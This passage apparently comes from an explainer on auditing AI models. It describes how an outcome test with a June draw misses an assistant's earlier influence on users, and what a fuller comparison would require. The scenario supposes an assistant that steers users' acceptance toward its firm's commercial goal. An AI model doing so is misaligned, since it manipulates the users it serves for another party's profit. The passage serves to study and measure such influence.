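The outcome test also misses the effect of the earlier remarks if the draw takes place in June, because both groups have already heard them. If those remarks had raised acceptance in the briefing group from 20 to 30 percent, the test would still show a gap of 12 points, although the assistant had raised acceptance by 22 points in total. To measure the full effect, the auditor would have to make the draw when users first sign up and give one group an assistant without the firm's goal. The comparison would take months, and the firm would have to run a second assistant that earned it less money.
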